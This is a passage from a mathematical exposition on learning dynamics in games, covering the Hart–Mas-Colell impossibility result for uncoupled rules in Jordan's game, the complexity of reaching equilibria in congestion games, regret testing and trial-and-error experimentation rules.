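where $\delta^*$ is a lower limit on the product of any two positive probabilities of the same agent. As agents approach a pure equilibrium these products go to zero. In the two-machine game $\delta^*$ has to be of order $\epsilon$ by the time the saving is down to $\epsilon$, so the bound is of order $1/\epsilon^3$, against a true time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

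Agents that can observe more than their own cost and strategy have much better guarantees. Barth and colleagues cite a randomised rule for identical jobs and machines in which each agent compares the load on its own machine with the load on another before it moves. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium in an expected $O(\log\log n+m^4)$ rounds for $n$ jobs and $m$ machines.

### Reaching an equilibrium and staying there

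A bound on the time to reach an approximate equilibrium covers only the first visit. Without perturbation, agents that reach a corner stay there permanently, whether it is an exact pure equilibrium or a bad outcome. The supermartingale property also limits the probability that agents near a pure equilibrium drift far from it. In the two-machine game, $F-2$ is nonnegative and never rises on average, so if it has fallen to 0.02, the probability that it ever climbs back to 0.4 is at most $0.02/0.4$, or 5%.

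Perturbation helps the agents leave bad corners but also pushes them away from good ones. With $\alpha=0.9$, $b=0.1$ and $M=2$, the ordinary pull towards $(1,0)$ balances the random pull away from it when each agent uses the wrong machine about 1.1% of the time. Each agent could then lower its cost by about 0.011 per round by never using the wrong machine. Reducing $b$ shrinks the error proportionally but slows learning by the same factor.

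The agents also do not stay near one equilibrium indefinitely. Bournez and Cohen argue that, with high probability, a perturbed process eventually remains close to an equilibrium forever. Their argument uses an inequality for processes that never rise on average, but they assume $F$ has this property only in states where it is above its starting level. Below that level the perturbation can push $F$ up, and over unlimited rounds it will sometimes push it far. They also observe that the perturbed process has a positive chance of visiting every region. In the two-machine game, the agents will therefore eventually leave $(1,0)$ and swap machines, though this may take an enormous number of rounds.

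An agent with a fully distributed rule keeps no count of rounds, so it cannot stop this by reducing $b$ and the perturbation over time.

### Who chooses the updating agent

Bournez and Cohen describe the agents' decisions as completely decentralised, but an agent has to know whether the lottery has selected it before it applies the update formula. Each agent therefore needs one extra bit of information per round, and exactly one agent must receive "yes" while all the others receive "no". This requires some form of coordination, such as a central scheduler, a token that agents pass around, or a shared random seed.

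*Log-linear learning*, an older rule, presents the same difficulty. One agent at a time revises its action, and it is exponentially more likely to choose better actions. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022) describes taking turns to update as a coordination burden and proposes a variant in which agents act independently. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, note that the usual analysis requires a highly structured environment and study how far they can relax that requirement.

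Agents can mostly do without the lottery if each one decides at random, independently of the others, whether to update in a given round. Zhu, Başar and Tembine study learning in which each player is either active or asleep in a given round, and only active players update. If each agent in the two-machine game wakes with probability 0.1, independently of the other, exactly one agent updates in 18% of rounds and both update in 1%. At $(0.6,0.3)$, $F$ then falls by about 0.00024 per round on average, and about 2% of that fall comes from the cross term. Agents can make simultaneous updates as rare as they like by waking less often, but they then learn more slowly. With $n$ agents, the wake-up probability has to be well below $1/n$ to keep overlaps rare, so each agent needs to know at least a rough upper limit on how many others there are.

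## A three-player game that defeats every smooth uncoupled rule

The convergence arguments for load balancing depend on a potential that falls on average as agents reduce their own costs, but most games have no potential. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth rule can lead to equilibrium in all games if each agent uses only the agents' current strategies and its own cost function. These agents know much more than own-cost learners do, since they see one another's mixed strategies.

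### Jordan's game

The finite example in the proof is a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three agents each choose A or B. Agent 1's cost is 1 if it makes the same choice as agent 2, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, agent 2's cost is 1 if it matches agent 3, and agent 3's cost is 1 if it matches agent 1. Hart and Mas-Colell use payoffs instead, with 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The agents could be three radio transmitters on two channels, where 2 disturbs 1, 3 disturbs 2, and 1 disturbs 3. The game is a task allocation game because an agent's cost depends on who shares its channel.

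| Agents 1, 2, 3 | Costs | Agent that gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B, A, B | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| B, A, A | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| B, B, A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| A, B, A | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| A, B, B | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first. If all three agents make the same choice, each has a cost of 1 and would lower it by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. It also has no potential, not even an ordinal one, because a potential would have to fall at each of the six switches and still return to its starting value.

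Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ chooses A, and count agent 1 as the agent after agent 3. Agent $i$'s expected cost is $x_{i+1}$ for A and $1-x_{i+1}$ for B. Suppose that in some equilibrium agent 1 always chose A. Agent 3 would then always choose B to avoid matching agent 1, and agent 2 would always choose A to avoid matching agent 3. But agent 1 would then match agent 2 and could lower its cost by switching to B. The same reasoning applies to the other agents and to B, so all three must randomise. An agent randomises in equilibrium only if its two actions have the same expected cost, which requires $x_{i+1}=\tfrac12$ for each $i$. The unique equilibrium is therefore $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

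### Why the equilibrium is unstable

An uncoupled rule in continuous time has the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=F_i(x_1,x_2,x_3;\,c_i),$$

where the only cost function on the right is the agent's own. Suppose such a rule leads to equilibrium in Jordan's game and in all games close to it. The equilibrium of each game must then be a stationary point. Hart and Mas-Colell also require it to be stable in the following sense. Let $J$ be the Jacobian matrix, whose entries are the derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$ at the equilibrium. Small deviations $u$ from equilibrium approximately follow $du/dt=Ju$, and they die out exponentially if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a negative real part.

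To get nearby games, let agent $i$ pay $h_i$ instead of 1 when it and the next agent are both on B. It is then indifferent when $x_{i+1}=h_i(1-x_{i+1})$, so the equilibrium has

$$x_{i+1}=\frac{h_i}{1+h_i}.$$

An agent's own equilibrium strategy thus depends on the costs of the agent that is trying to avoid it. (Hart and Mas-Colell vary the payoff for a mismatch instead, which changes the incentives in the same way.)

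Raising $h_3$ from 1 to $13/12$ while leaving the other two at 1 moves the equilibrium to $(0.52,0.5,0.5)$. Agent 1 must stand still there, because a rule that leads to equilibrium must stop at it. But agent 1's cost function is the same as in Jordan's game, so under an uncoupled rule agent 1 must also stand still at that point in Jordan's game, where it is not an equilibrium. The same argument holds for every $x_1$ close to $\tfrac12$, with $h_3=x_1/(1-x_1)$. So $F_1$ is zero along a line segment through the equilibrium of Jordan's game, and $\partial F_1/\partial x_1=0$ there.

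The same holds for agents 2 and 3, so every diagonal entry of $J$ is zero. Their sum, the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Three numbers with negative real parts cannot add up to zero, so the rule cannot satisfy the stability condition.

More is true. Changing $h_2$ and $h_3$ together shows that agent 1 must also stand still when only $x_1$ and $x_3$ deviate. It can react only to agent 2. The matrix therefore has the form

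$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&c&0\\0&0&d\\e&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$. If $cde$ is not zero, at least one of them has a positive real part, and most small deviations grow.

One example is the replicator equation from the previous section, which in this game is $dx_i/dt=x_i(1-x_i)(1-2x_{i+1})$, up to a constant that only sets the speed. Here $c=d=e=-\tfrac12$, and the eigenvalues are $-\tfrac12$ and approximately $0.25\pm0.43\,i$. If all three agents deviate by the same amount in the same direction, they return to equilibrium. Differences between them oscillate and grow at a rate of 0.25, so play spirals outwards.

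Hart and Mas-Colell note that the trace is also zero at the completely mixed equilibrium of other games, provided the rule has to work for a suitable family of games around them. In the game with two agents and two machines, the replicator equation has eigenvalues $\tfrac18$ and $-\tfrac18$ at the mixed equilibrium. This instability matters little because the agents then move to a pure equilibrium, whereas Jordan's game has no other equilibrium.

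### The conditions of the theorem

The impossibility result depends on requiring one rule to work in many games. For Jordan's game alone, the rule $dx_i/dt=\tfrac12-x_i$ is uncoupled and always converges to the equilibrium, but it fails if any $h_i$ differs from 1. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the impossibility holds even if the rule only has to work in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of Jordan's game.

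The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time in which the current strategies alone determine the direction of movement, so the rules have no memory or clock. $F_i$ must be continuously differentiable, which excludes rules that change direction abruptly at a threshold. The stability condition excludes rules that approach equilibrium more slowly than exponentially. This last exclusion matters when $cde=0$, because all the eigenvalues are then zero and the linear approximation does not determine whether deviations grow.

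The theorem applies to fully distributed rules through their small-step limit. Agent $i$'s average update depends on the agent's own cost function and on everyone's current strategies, which determine how likely each cost is. If the update formula is smooth, the limit is therefore a smooth uncoupled equation, and it cannot lead to equilibrium in every game near Jordan's. The argument does not cover what the random process can achieve with a fixed step.

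Restricting the family of games can remove the obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell point out in a footnote that a special family gives each agent information about the others' costs. The clearest case is a two-player zero-sum game, where one agent's cost is the negative of the other's. The proof changes agent 3's costs without changing agent 1's, but in a two-player zero-sum game, changing one agent's costs always changes the other's.

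In a potential game, an agent can get part of this information from its own costs. When agent 1 changes its action, the cost difference between two of agent 2's actions changes by an amount that agent 1 can calculate from its own cost function. Every potential game also has a pure equilibrium. If that equilibrium is strict, a small change in other agents' costs does not move it, so the first step of the proof does not apply. A rule can therefore converge to such equilibria without using any information about other agents' costs.

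### One more round of memory

Agents could search for an equilibrium by trying random combinations of actions, but they need a way to tell when to stop. No agent can recognise an equilibrium alone, because it can only check whether its own action is a best reply. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, study how much memory agents need to overcome this. Their agents play in rounds, see everyone's actions, know their own payoffs and may randomise.

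If the agents recall only the latest round, no uncoupled rule of this kind always reaches a pure equilibrium when one exists. The counterexample adds a third action, C, to a version of Jordan's game, so that the only pure equilibrium is for all three agents to choose C. If an agent's current action is a best reply, one can change the other agents' payoffs so that the current combination becomes the only pure equilibrium. The agent must keep its action in that game, and since its own payoffs are the same in both games, it must also keep its action in the original. If the agents start from A, B, A, two of them are always best-replying, so only one can change its action in each round. At most one agent ever plays C at a time, and they never reach the equilibrium.

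Recalling two rounds is enough. If everyone has just played the same actions twice in a row, and an agent's own action is a best reply, the agent plays that action again. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. A pure equilibrium that occurs twice in a row then lasts forever, and from any other state there is a positive chance of reaching such a repeated equilibrium within three rounds. Repetition acts as a common signal because all the agents see it and check their own actions at the same time. Own-cost learners cannot use this rule because they do not see whether the others have repeated their actions.

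With this rule, two agents on two identical machines need ten rounds on average. But with 20 agents on two machines, all 20 random choices have to come out the same twice in a row, which first happens after about a million rounds on average.

Agents need to remember more to reach mixed equilibria. In Hart and Mas-Colell's first construction, they look for a block of $K$ rounds that repeats, and each agent checks whether its own action frequencies in the block are a good reply to the others' frequencies. The long-run frequency of each agent's actions then converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the play itself can look quite different. In Jordan's game, if all three agents alternate together between A and B, each uses A half the time, as in equilibrium. They all pass the test and keep alternating, yet each has a cost of 1 in every round instead of the equilibrium average of $\tfrac12$.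 Remembering a fixed number of past rounds, however large, is not enough to make the agents' probabilities in each round converge. Hart and Mas-Colell achieve this with finite automata, which can store other things besides recent actions.

### When agents see only their own costs

*Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proves that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge with probability 1 to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. It also constructs a completely uncoupled rule that converges with probability 1 to approximate equilibria. An earlier version of the same title (Babichenko, 2010) states the impossibility for rules with finite memory, and shows that it holds even if agents only have to play a pure equilibrium in a share of rounds that tends to 1. The rule for approximate equilibria in that version also needs only finite memory.

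An agent that sees only its own costs has to try its other actions to learn whether it could do better. If it does so with a small fixed probability, it is no longer playing a pure equilibrium, but its strategy can still be within $\epsilon$ of a best reply. Regret testing uses this margin for experiments. Agents keep a strategy until an experiment shows that another would have done noticeably better.

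The impossibility also applies to fully distributed rules, since they use no more information. The positive result may not carry over, because those rules cannot keep separate records of past experiments. The qualifier "almost all games" matters for congestion games, which are exact potential games. Exact potential games occupy zero volume in the space of all games with given actions, so the theorem does not rule out a rule that works in all of them.

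### Extra internal states

Memory helps in continuous time too. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study rules in which each agent keeps extra variables besides its mixed strategy. One of the rules they discuss lets agents react to a forecast. In Jordan's game, let $d_i=1-2x_{i+1}$ be agent $i$'s expected cost on B minus its expected cost on A. The agent keeps a running average $z_i$ of this difference,

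$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\lambda(d_i-z_i),$$

and uses $d_i+\gamma\lambda(d_i-z_i)$ in place of $d_i$ in the replicator equation. The term $\lambda(d_i-z_i)$ estimates how fast the difference is changing, so the agent responds to its likely value $\gamma$ time units ahead.

With $\lambda=10$ and $\gamma=2$, all eigenvalues have negative real parts, and small deviations shrink at a rate of about 0.25. An agent's strategy still has no direct effect on its own rate of change, as the proof requires. But each running average adds $-\lambda$ to the diagonal of the larger Jacobian, so the eigenvalues add up to $-30$ instead of zero.

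Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any finite game with an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium that satisfies a regularity condition, some higher-order replicator rule makes that equilibrium locally stable. The same rule also works in games close enough to the original. The guarantee applies only if agents start near the equilibrium.

If all costs in Jordan's game are multiplied by the same factor, however, the rule above remains stable only for factors between about 0.5 and 1.8. Outside that range, the agents react too weakly or too strongly to their forecasts. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that every higher-order gradient rule in the class they study fails in some rescaled version of the game.

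Their later paper identifies a problem besides scale. It describes two games with four agents in which each agent has the same payoff matrix in both. In one game, agent 1's payoff depends on agent 2, agent 2's on agent 3, agent 3's on agent 4, and agent 4's on agent 1. In the other, agents 1 and 4 affect each other's payoffs, and so do agents 2 and 3. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the Jacobians of the two games differ only by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs. Stability in both games would require the same sign, so no rule in a broad class can be stable at the mixed equilibrium of both.

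Someone therefore has to choose the rule's parameters to suit the game, even though the agents need no information about it. Toonsi and Shamma also give a version for agents that see only their own realised payoffs. It converges to the chosen mixed equilibrium with positive probability, but not with certainty. Its step size shrinks with the number of rounds, so each agent needs a round counter as well as the extra variables, and the rule is not fully distributed.

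Stabilising a mixed equilibrium can also make agents behave badly in other environments. Toonsi and Shamma show that in a two-agent game where both prefer to match, agents using replicator or gradient rules can stabilise the mixed equilibrium only if the extra variables are unstable on their own. In their example, an agent that faces constant payoffs of 1 and 0 ends up always choosing the action with payoff 0. The same obstacle applies to the mixed equilibrium of the two-machine game.

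### How much the agents must communicate

The rule that waits for a repeated combination always reaches a pure equilibrium if there is one, but it can take impractically long. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, prove that this slowness is unavoidable for general games. They count the bits that agents must exchange to find an equilibrium when each agent initially knows only its own payoff function, with no limit on private calculation.

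This gives a lower bound on the number of rounds. If $n$ agents have two actions each, one round reveals at most $n$ bits, one for each agent's choice, so exchanging $B$ bits takes at least $B/n$ rounds. The bound also applies to agents that see only their own costs, because an agent that sees the others' actions can work out its own cost.

Hart and Mansour show that the number of bits agents must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 30 agents and two actions each, a single agent's payoff function has more than a billion entries. According to an earlier version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, very simple procedures have similar exponential upper bounds, so cleverer rules cannot do much better in the worst case. By contrast, the communication needed to reach a correlated equilibrium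 is only polynomial in the number of agents.

Finding equilibria can also be hard in potential games. Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, explain that Hart and Mansour's argument already gives an exponential bound for pure equilibria in ordinal potential games, and they extend the hardness to exact potential games. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, show that the problem remains hard when mixed equilibria are allowed. With $n$ agents and two actions each, the agents must exchange at least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ bits. With two agents and $N$ actions each, they must exchange at least $N^{c'}$ bits. Here $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants.

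This does not settle the matter for congestion games, because although every potential game is equivalent to some congestion game, the conversion can require an enormous number of resources. To turn their hard games with $2n$ agents into congestion games, Babichenko and Rubinstein introduce a separate resource for each combination of all the agents' actions, which takes more than $2^{2n}$ resources. Each resource has a nonzero cost only when every agent uses it.

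In a road network with 100 drivers and 50 roads, by contrast, 5,000 numbers describe the cost of every road at every level of use. If the drivers know which routes each of them can take, they can announce these costs and each compute the same equilibrium. This is why, as Babichenko and Rubinstein note, their bound cannot extend to games with polynomially many resources. In ordinary congestion games, then, the amount of communication needed does not prevent agents from reaching an exact equilibrium. But the announcements require an agreed code and schedule, which own-cost learners do not have.

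### Exact equilibria are hard to compute

Finding an exact equilibrium may take too long even when the whole game is known. Computer scientists describe this difficulty with two classes of problems, PLS and PPAD, whose solutions always exist. A solution exists in PLS because repeated improvement must eventually stop, and in PPAD by the kind of argument used to prove fixed-point theorems. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is among the hardest problems in PLS. A mixed equilibrium of such a game might be easier to find, since both arguments guarantee that it exists.

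Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is as hard as any problem that belongs to both classes. Their hard games involve complicated interactions between groups of five agents. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) extended the result to ordinary-looking traffic networks in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*. In these networks, each agent travels from its own starting point to its own destination, and the delay on each road is a constant times the number of agents using it.

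These results also limit learning rules, because a single computer can simulate all the agents. If their rule needed little computation per round and always reached an exact equilibrium in polynomially many rounds, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for every problem in the intersection of PLS and PPAD. Most experts doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

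The results concern the worst case. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) argues that the hard instances for pure equilibria depend on exact costs, which real travel costs are unlikely to match. It uses smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's running time after small random changes to the problem.

Approximate equilibria in potential games are much easier to reach. If agents take turns, and each moves only when it can reduce its cost by more than $\epsilon$, every move lowers the potential by more than $\epsilon$. With costs scaled suitably, Babichenko and Rubinstein bound the number of moves by a constant times $n/\epsilon$. Ignoring the constant, the bound for 50 agents is 5,000 moves when $\epsilon=0.01$ and about $6\times10^{16}$ when $\epsilon=2^{-50}$.

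The hardness results are compatible with polynomial-time convergence because finding an exact equilibrium can require a very small $\epsilon$. Anagnostides and colleagues use a lemma that turns a sufficiently accurate approximate solution into an exact one, but the required $\epsilon$ may be exponentially small. A number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$ is then exponential, but it remains modest for a fixed $\epsilon$. The polynomial bounds for agents that see only their total travel cost are also for approximate equilibria. Roughgarden explains that in general games, however, two agents with $N$ actions each may need to exchange at least $N^c$ bits, for some constant $c>0$, even to reach an approximate equilibrium with a fixed margin.

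The difficulty can return when the margin is relative. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) describes a theorem of Chien and Sinclair that, in congestion games satisfying three restrictions, agents who move only when they save a large enough fraction of their cost reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. When delays may be positive or negative, finding such an equilibrium becomes PLS-complete, even if all agents have the same routes and delays rise only gradually. An agent's total cost may then be close to zero because positive and negative delays nearly cancel, which makes a small fraction of that cost a very strict margin.

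## Searching for equilibrium by experiment

Agents that see only their own costs can play close to equilibrium most of the time, even in games without a potential, if they remember the results of their experiments and choose at random whenever they decide to change. It may take them a very long time to get there.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, imagine an agent that keeps a shelf of hats. Each hat contains $h$ tickets with the names of actions on them, so a hat is a mixed strategy whose probabilities are multiples of $1/h$. The shelf has one hat for every such strategy. A day consists of $s$ rounds, and the agent follows four steps:

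1. In each round it draws a ticket from its current hat, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. With a small probability $\lambda$ in each round, the telephone rings, and the agent absent-mindedly picks an action uniformly at random instead.
3. At the end of the day it works out its average cost off the phone, and the average cost of each action during calls.
4. If some action was cheaper during calls by more than a tolerance $\tau$, the agent picks a new hat at random, and every hat has a probability of at least $\gamma$. Otherwise it keeps its hat for another day.

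The calls serve as the experiment. Because the other agent keeps the same hat all day, the average cost of machine A during calls estimates what the agent's average cost would have been if it had used A all day. In the two-machine game with $p=0.6$, $q=0.3$ and $\tau=0.1$, agent 1's average cost is 1.46, and it would be 1.3 on A. After a long enough day, agent 1 almost certainly notices the difference and redraws. Agent 2 could reduce its average cost by only 0.06, so it probably keeps its hat.

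Foster and Young prove that for any finite two-person game and any $\epsilon>0$ there are parameters with the following property: at every sufficiently late time, the agents' strategies form an $\epsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The proof compares how easily the agents find an equilibrium with how rarely they leave it. Close to equilibrium, an agent redraws only when sampling error misleads it, and the chance of this is at most $ae^{-bs}$ for some positive $a$ and $b$, so it falls exponentially with the length of the day. Away from equilibrium, at least one agent redraws with probability above one half. Unless an agent has an action that is best whatever the other does, which needs a separate argument, the agents then reach a particular near-equilibrium pair of hats within two days with probability at least $\gamma^3/8$. In the long run, each bad pair of hats therefore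 takes up a share of days no larger than

$$\frac{16\,a\,e^{-bs}}{\gamma^3}.$$

Since $\gamma$ does not depend on $s$, longer days make departures rarer without increasing the number of days the search takes.

The difficult case is when only one agent is dissatisfied but both have to change to reach equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose agent 1 pays 1 if the coins differ and agent 2 pays 1 if they match. Agent 1 shows heads half the time and agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 2 cannot do better, so it keeps its strategy, although it would have to randomise in equilibrium. Agent 1 could save $\tfrac12$, so it draws a new strategy at random. If the new strategy shows heads 70% of the time, agent 2 could save 0.4 and agent 1 could still save 0.3. Both agents then draw new strategies, and the new pair may be an equilibrium.

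This step needs a tolerance that suits the game. An agent may keep a strategy too long if that strategy is almost, but not quite, best against everything the other agents can do. The proof doesn't cover games with such strategies when the parameters are fixed, and Foster and Young do not know whether excluding them is necessary.

When each player has two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, their explicit bounds allow a tolerance of about 0.0002 and one call in about 77,000 rounds, and require a day of more than $10^{17}$ rounds. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but much shorter days may work in practice.

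### From most of the time to almost surely

With fixed parameters, the agents keep leaving equilibrium and finding it again. Foster and Young show that if the agents slowly tighten the parameters, the probability of being far from equilibrium at time $t$ goes to zero in any two-person game. The agents could still move far from equilibrium infinitely often.

Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, remove both this weakness and the limit to two agents. In their version, an agent draws from all its mixed strategies instead of a finite set, and with a small probability it redraws even when satisfied. No starting point can then trap the agents permanently.

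With three or more agents, some may be satisfied with strategies that belong to no equilibrium, so the others cannot reach one by redrawing their own. Germano and Lugosi prove that in almost all games, these redraws have a positive chance of making one of the satisfied agents dissatisfied. All agents may therefore be redrawing at once within as many blocks as there are agents, and their new strategies may together be near an equilibrium.

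To get almost sure convergence, the agents go through a series of stages. In stage $\ell$ they aim for an accuracy of $\epsilon_\ell=2^{-\ell}$, using longer blocks and a stricter test than in the previous stage. For large enough $\ell$, the chance of ending stage $\ell$ away from equilibrium is at most $\epsilon_\ell$. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages end that way.

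But restarting the search at every new stage would send the agents away from equilibrium again. Germano and Lugosi therefore have an agent whose regret is small redraw only within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon_\ell}$ of the strategy it held at the end of the previous stage. The agent searches everywhere only if its regret is large. The mixed strategies then converge with probability 1 to a single Nash equilibrium in almost every finite game.

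For the remaining games, each agent begins, before play starts, by adding a small random amount to its payoff for every combination of actions. This almost surely turns the game into one the theorem covers, and an equilibrium of the altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original.

In the basic procedure, agents see one another's actions, but they can instead estimate regret from their own payoffs. Each agent tries each action in a few randomly chosen rounds of every block and compares the results with the rest of the block. Germano and Lugosi state that all their results still hold with this change. However, their argument for the exceptional games does not carry over directly, because an agent must see the combination of actions to add a different amount for each one.

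### Simpler rules when improvement leads somewhere

Agents can use far simpler learning rules in a *weakly acyclic* game. In such a game, agents can reach a pure equilibrium from any combination of actions by some sequence of moves in which one agent moves at a time and each move lowers the mover's cost. All potential games, including congestion games, are weakly acyclic, but Jordan's game is not. In *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) propose three learning rules, one of them for a narrower class of games.

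*Safe experimentation* is for games in which all agents always have the same cost. Each agent remembers its lowest cost so far and the action it took when it had that cost. It repeats that action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks one at random. Whenever its cost is lower than the remembered one, it remembers the new cost and action instead. When the agents first play the combination of actions with the lowest cost, they all record that cost in the same round and never change their remembered actions again.

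When costs differ between agents, old records can mislead them. Suppose machine A costs 1 when used alone and 3 when shared, and machine B costs 2 alone and 4 shared. Agent 1 uses A and agent 2 uses B. If both happen to try the other machine in the same round, agent 2 gets a cost of 1, its lowest so far, and adopts A. Agent 1 goes back to A because its cost there was once 1. Both now remember A with the lowest possible cost, so they keep sharing it at a cost of 3 each, except when one of them experiments.

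*Simple experimentation* avoids this by letting the remembered cost rise. An agent remembers a baseline action and cost. As before, it plays the baseline action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random. If it tries a different action and incurs less than its baseline cost, it adopts the new action and cost as its baseline. Otherwise, it keeps the old baseline. Whenever it plays its baseline action, it replaces the baseline cost with the cost it just incurred.

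### From a shared machine to a split

Here is a possible run of simple experimentation in the two-machine game, starting with both agents on A. The last two columns show what each agent remembers after each round.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cost to each | Agent 1 remembers | Agent 2 remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 2 | A, 2 | A, 2 |
| 2 | B (trial) | A | 1 | B, 1 | A, 1 |
| 3 | B | A | 1 | B, 1 | A, 1 |
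| 4 | B | B (trial) | 2 | B, 2 | A, 1 |
| 5 | B | A | 1 | B, 1 | A, 1 |

Agent 1's trial in round 2 succeeds, and the agents now use different strategies. Agent 2's trial in round 4 fails, so agent 2 goes back to A. Agent 1 briefly expects a cost of 2, but one ordinary round corrects this.

With $\epsilon=0.1$, each agent tries the other machine in 5% of rounds, since half of its random picks are the baseline action. Exactly one agent does so in 9.5% of rounds, so the agents share a machine for about 11 rounds on average before they split.

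The split ends only after three trials in two consecutive rounds. One agent's trial has to fail, as in round 4, and both agents have to try the other machine in the next round. Agent 1 then has a cost of 1 on A and adopts it, because it remembers a cost of 2. Agent 2 has a cost of 1 on B, which is no better than what it remembers, and returns to A. This sequence puts both agents back on A, but it happens only about once in 4,400 rounds. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the agents need about 100 rounds to split and then stay split for about four million rounds.

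Marden and colleagues use this comparison in a general proof. In a weakly acyclic game, one well-chosen trial is enough for the next step towards equilibrium, but leaving an equilibrium takes at least two trials at the same time or in close succession. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the agents' chance of leaving an equilibrium therefore falls much faster than their chance of reaching one. For any probability below 1, a small enough $\epsilon$ ensures that the agents play a pure equilibrium with at least that probability at any sufficiently late time.

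### Noisy costs

Simple experimentation relies on exact costs. If a machine's cost varies slightly between rounds, an agent may switch to a worse machine after one lucky round. The third rule, *sample experimentation*, compares average costs instead, because independent noise with mean zero averages out over many rounds. Each agent keeps its baseline action for a phase of $m$ rounds and occasionally tries the others. At the end of the phase, it lists the actions whose average cost was lower than the baseline's by at least a tolerance $\delta$. If the list is not empty, the agent keeps its baseline with probability $\omega$ and otherwise picks a new one from the list at random.

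The probability $\omega$ of staying put keeps the agents from switching back and forth together. If both start on A and find that B has a lower cost, then for $\omega=\tfrac12$, exactly one of them moves with probability $\tfrac12$.

The theorem holds for long enough phases, but the other parameters depend on the game. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between two distinct costs of the same agent. Trials must be rare enough that they do not distort other agents' averages. Suppose there are 100 agents, costs span a range of 1, and the smallest difference is 0.01. With a tolerance of half that difference, the theorem allows each agent about one trial in 80,000 rounds.

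### Trial and error with moods

In a game that is not weakly acyclic, agents that accept only improvements may cycle forever even when a pure equilibrium exists. Young's *Learning by Trial and Error* (2008) lets agents escape such cycles. Each agent has a benchmark action, a benchmark cost and one of four moods. It distinguishes between a failed trial of its own and a cost increase caused by another agent. If another agent caused the increase, it waits a round to see whether the change lasts.

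| Mood | What the agent plays | Cost below benchmark | Cost equal | Cost above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, no trial | Benchmark action | Hopeful | Content | Watchful |
| Content, trial (probability $\epsilon$) | Another action | Content, with new action and cost as benchmarks | Content, benchmarks unchanged | Content, benchmarks unchanged |
| Hopeful | Benchmark action | Content, with the lower cost as benchmark | Content | Watchful |
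| Watchful | Benchmark action | Hopeful | Content | Discontent |
| Discontent | Random action | Content or still discontent | Content or still discontent | Content or still discontent |

A discontent agent becomes content with a probability that may depend on the cost it has just incurred and on its old benchmark. If it becomes content, the action it has just played and the resulting cost become its new benchmarks. The probability only has to be bounded away from 0 and 1.

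In the two-machine game, suppose the agents are using different machines and agent 2 tries agent 1's machine once. Agent 1 becomes watchful, then content again a round later. If agent 2 tries agent 1's machine twice in a row, agent 1 becomes discontent and starts choosing at random.

Discontent agents make the rule work in games with improvement cycles. While they choose at random, they change other agents' costs, which can make those agents discontent too. Eventually everyone may be searching at once, and then there is a positive chance that all of them pick their part of an equilibrium and become content in the same round. Leaving an equilibrium for good, however, requires at least two trials. Young proves that the share of rounds in which the agents play a pure equilibrium can be made as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough $\epsilon$. Talebi gives the share as at least $1-\epsilon$,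 which is slightly too high, because two content agents that have split both stay put in only about $1-2\epsilon$ of rounds.

The theorem requires a pure equilibrium and *interdependence*, which means that any group of agents that leaves somebody out can change the cost of at least one outsider by switching actions. Load balancing satisfies this condition if every agent can use every machine and costs strictly rise with load, since a member of the group can always join or leave an outsider's machine. In Young's counterexample, a third agent's cost never changes, so once content, it keeps its action forever. For one of its two actions, the other two agents have no equilibrium. Two-agent games do not need the condition.

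The choice of probabilities for discontent agents does not affect the theorem, but it affects which equilibrium the agents play. Talebi simulated three choices in a two-player game with two pure equilibria. The first equilibrium accounted for 47%, 72% and 12.5% of equilibrium play under the three choices.

### How the rules escape the impossibility theorems

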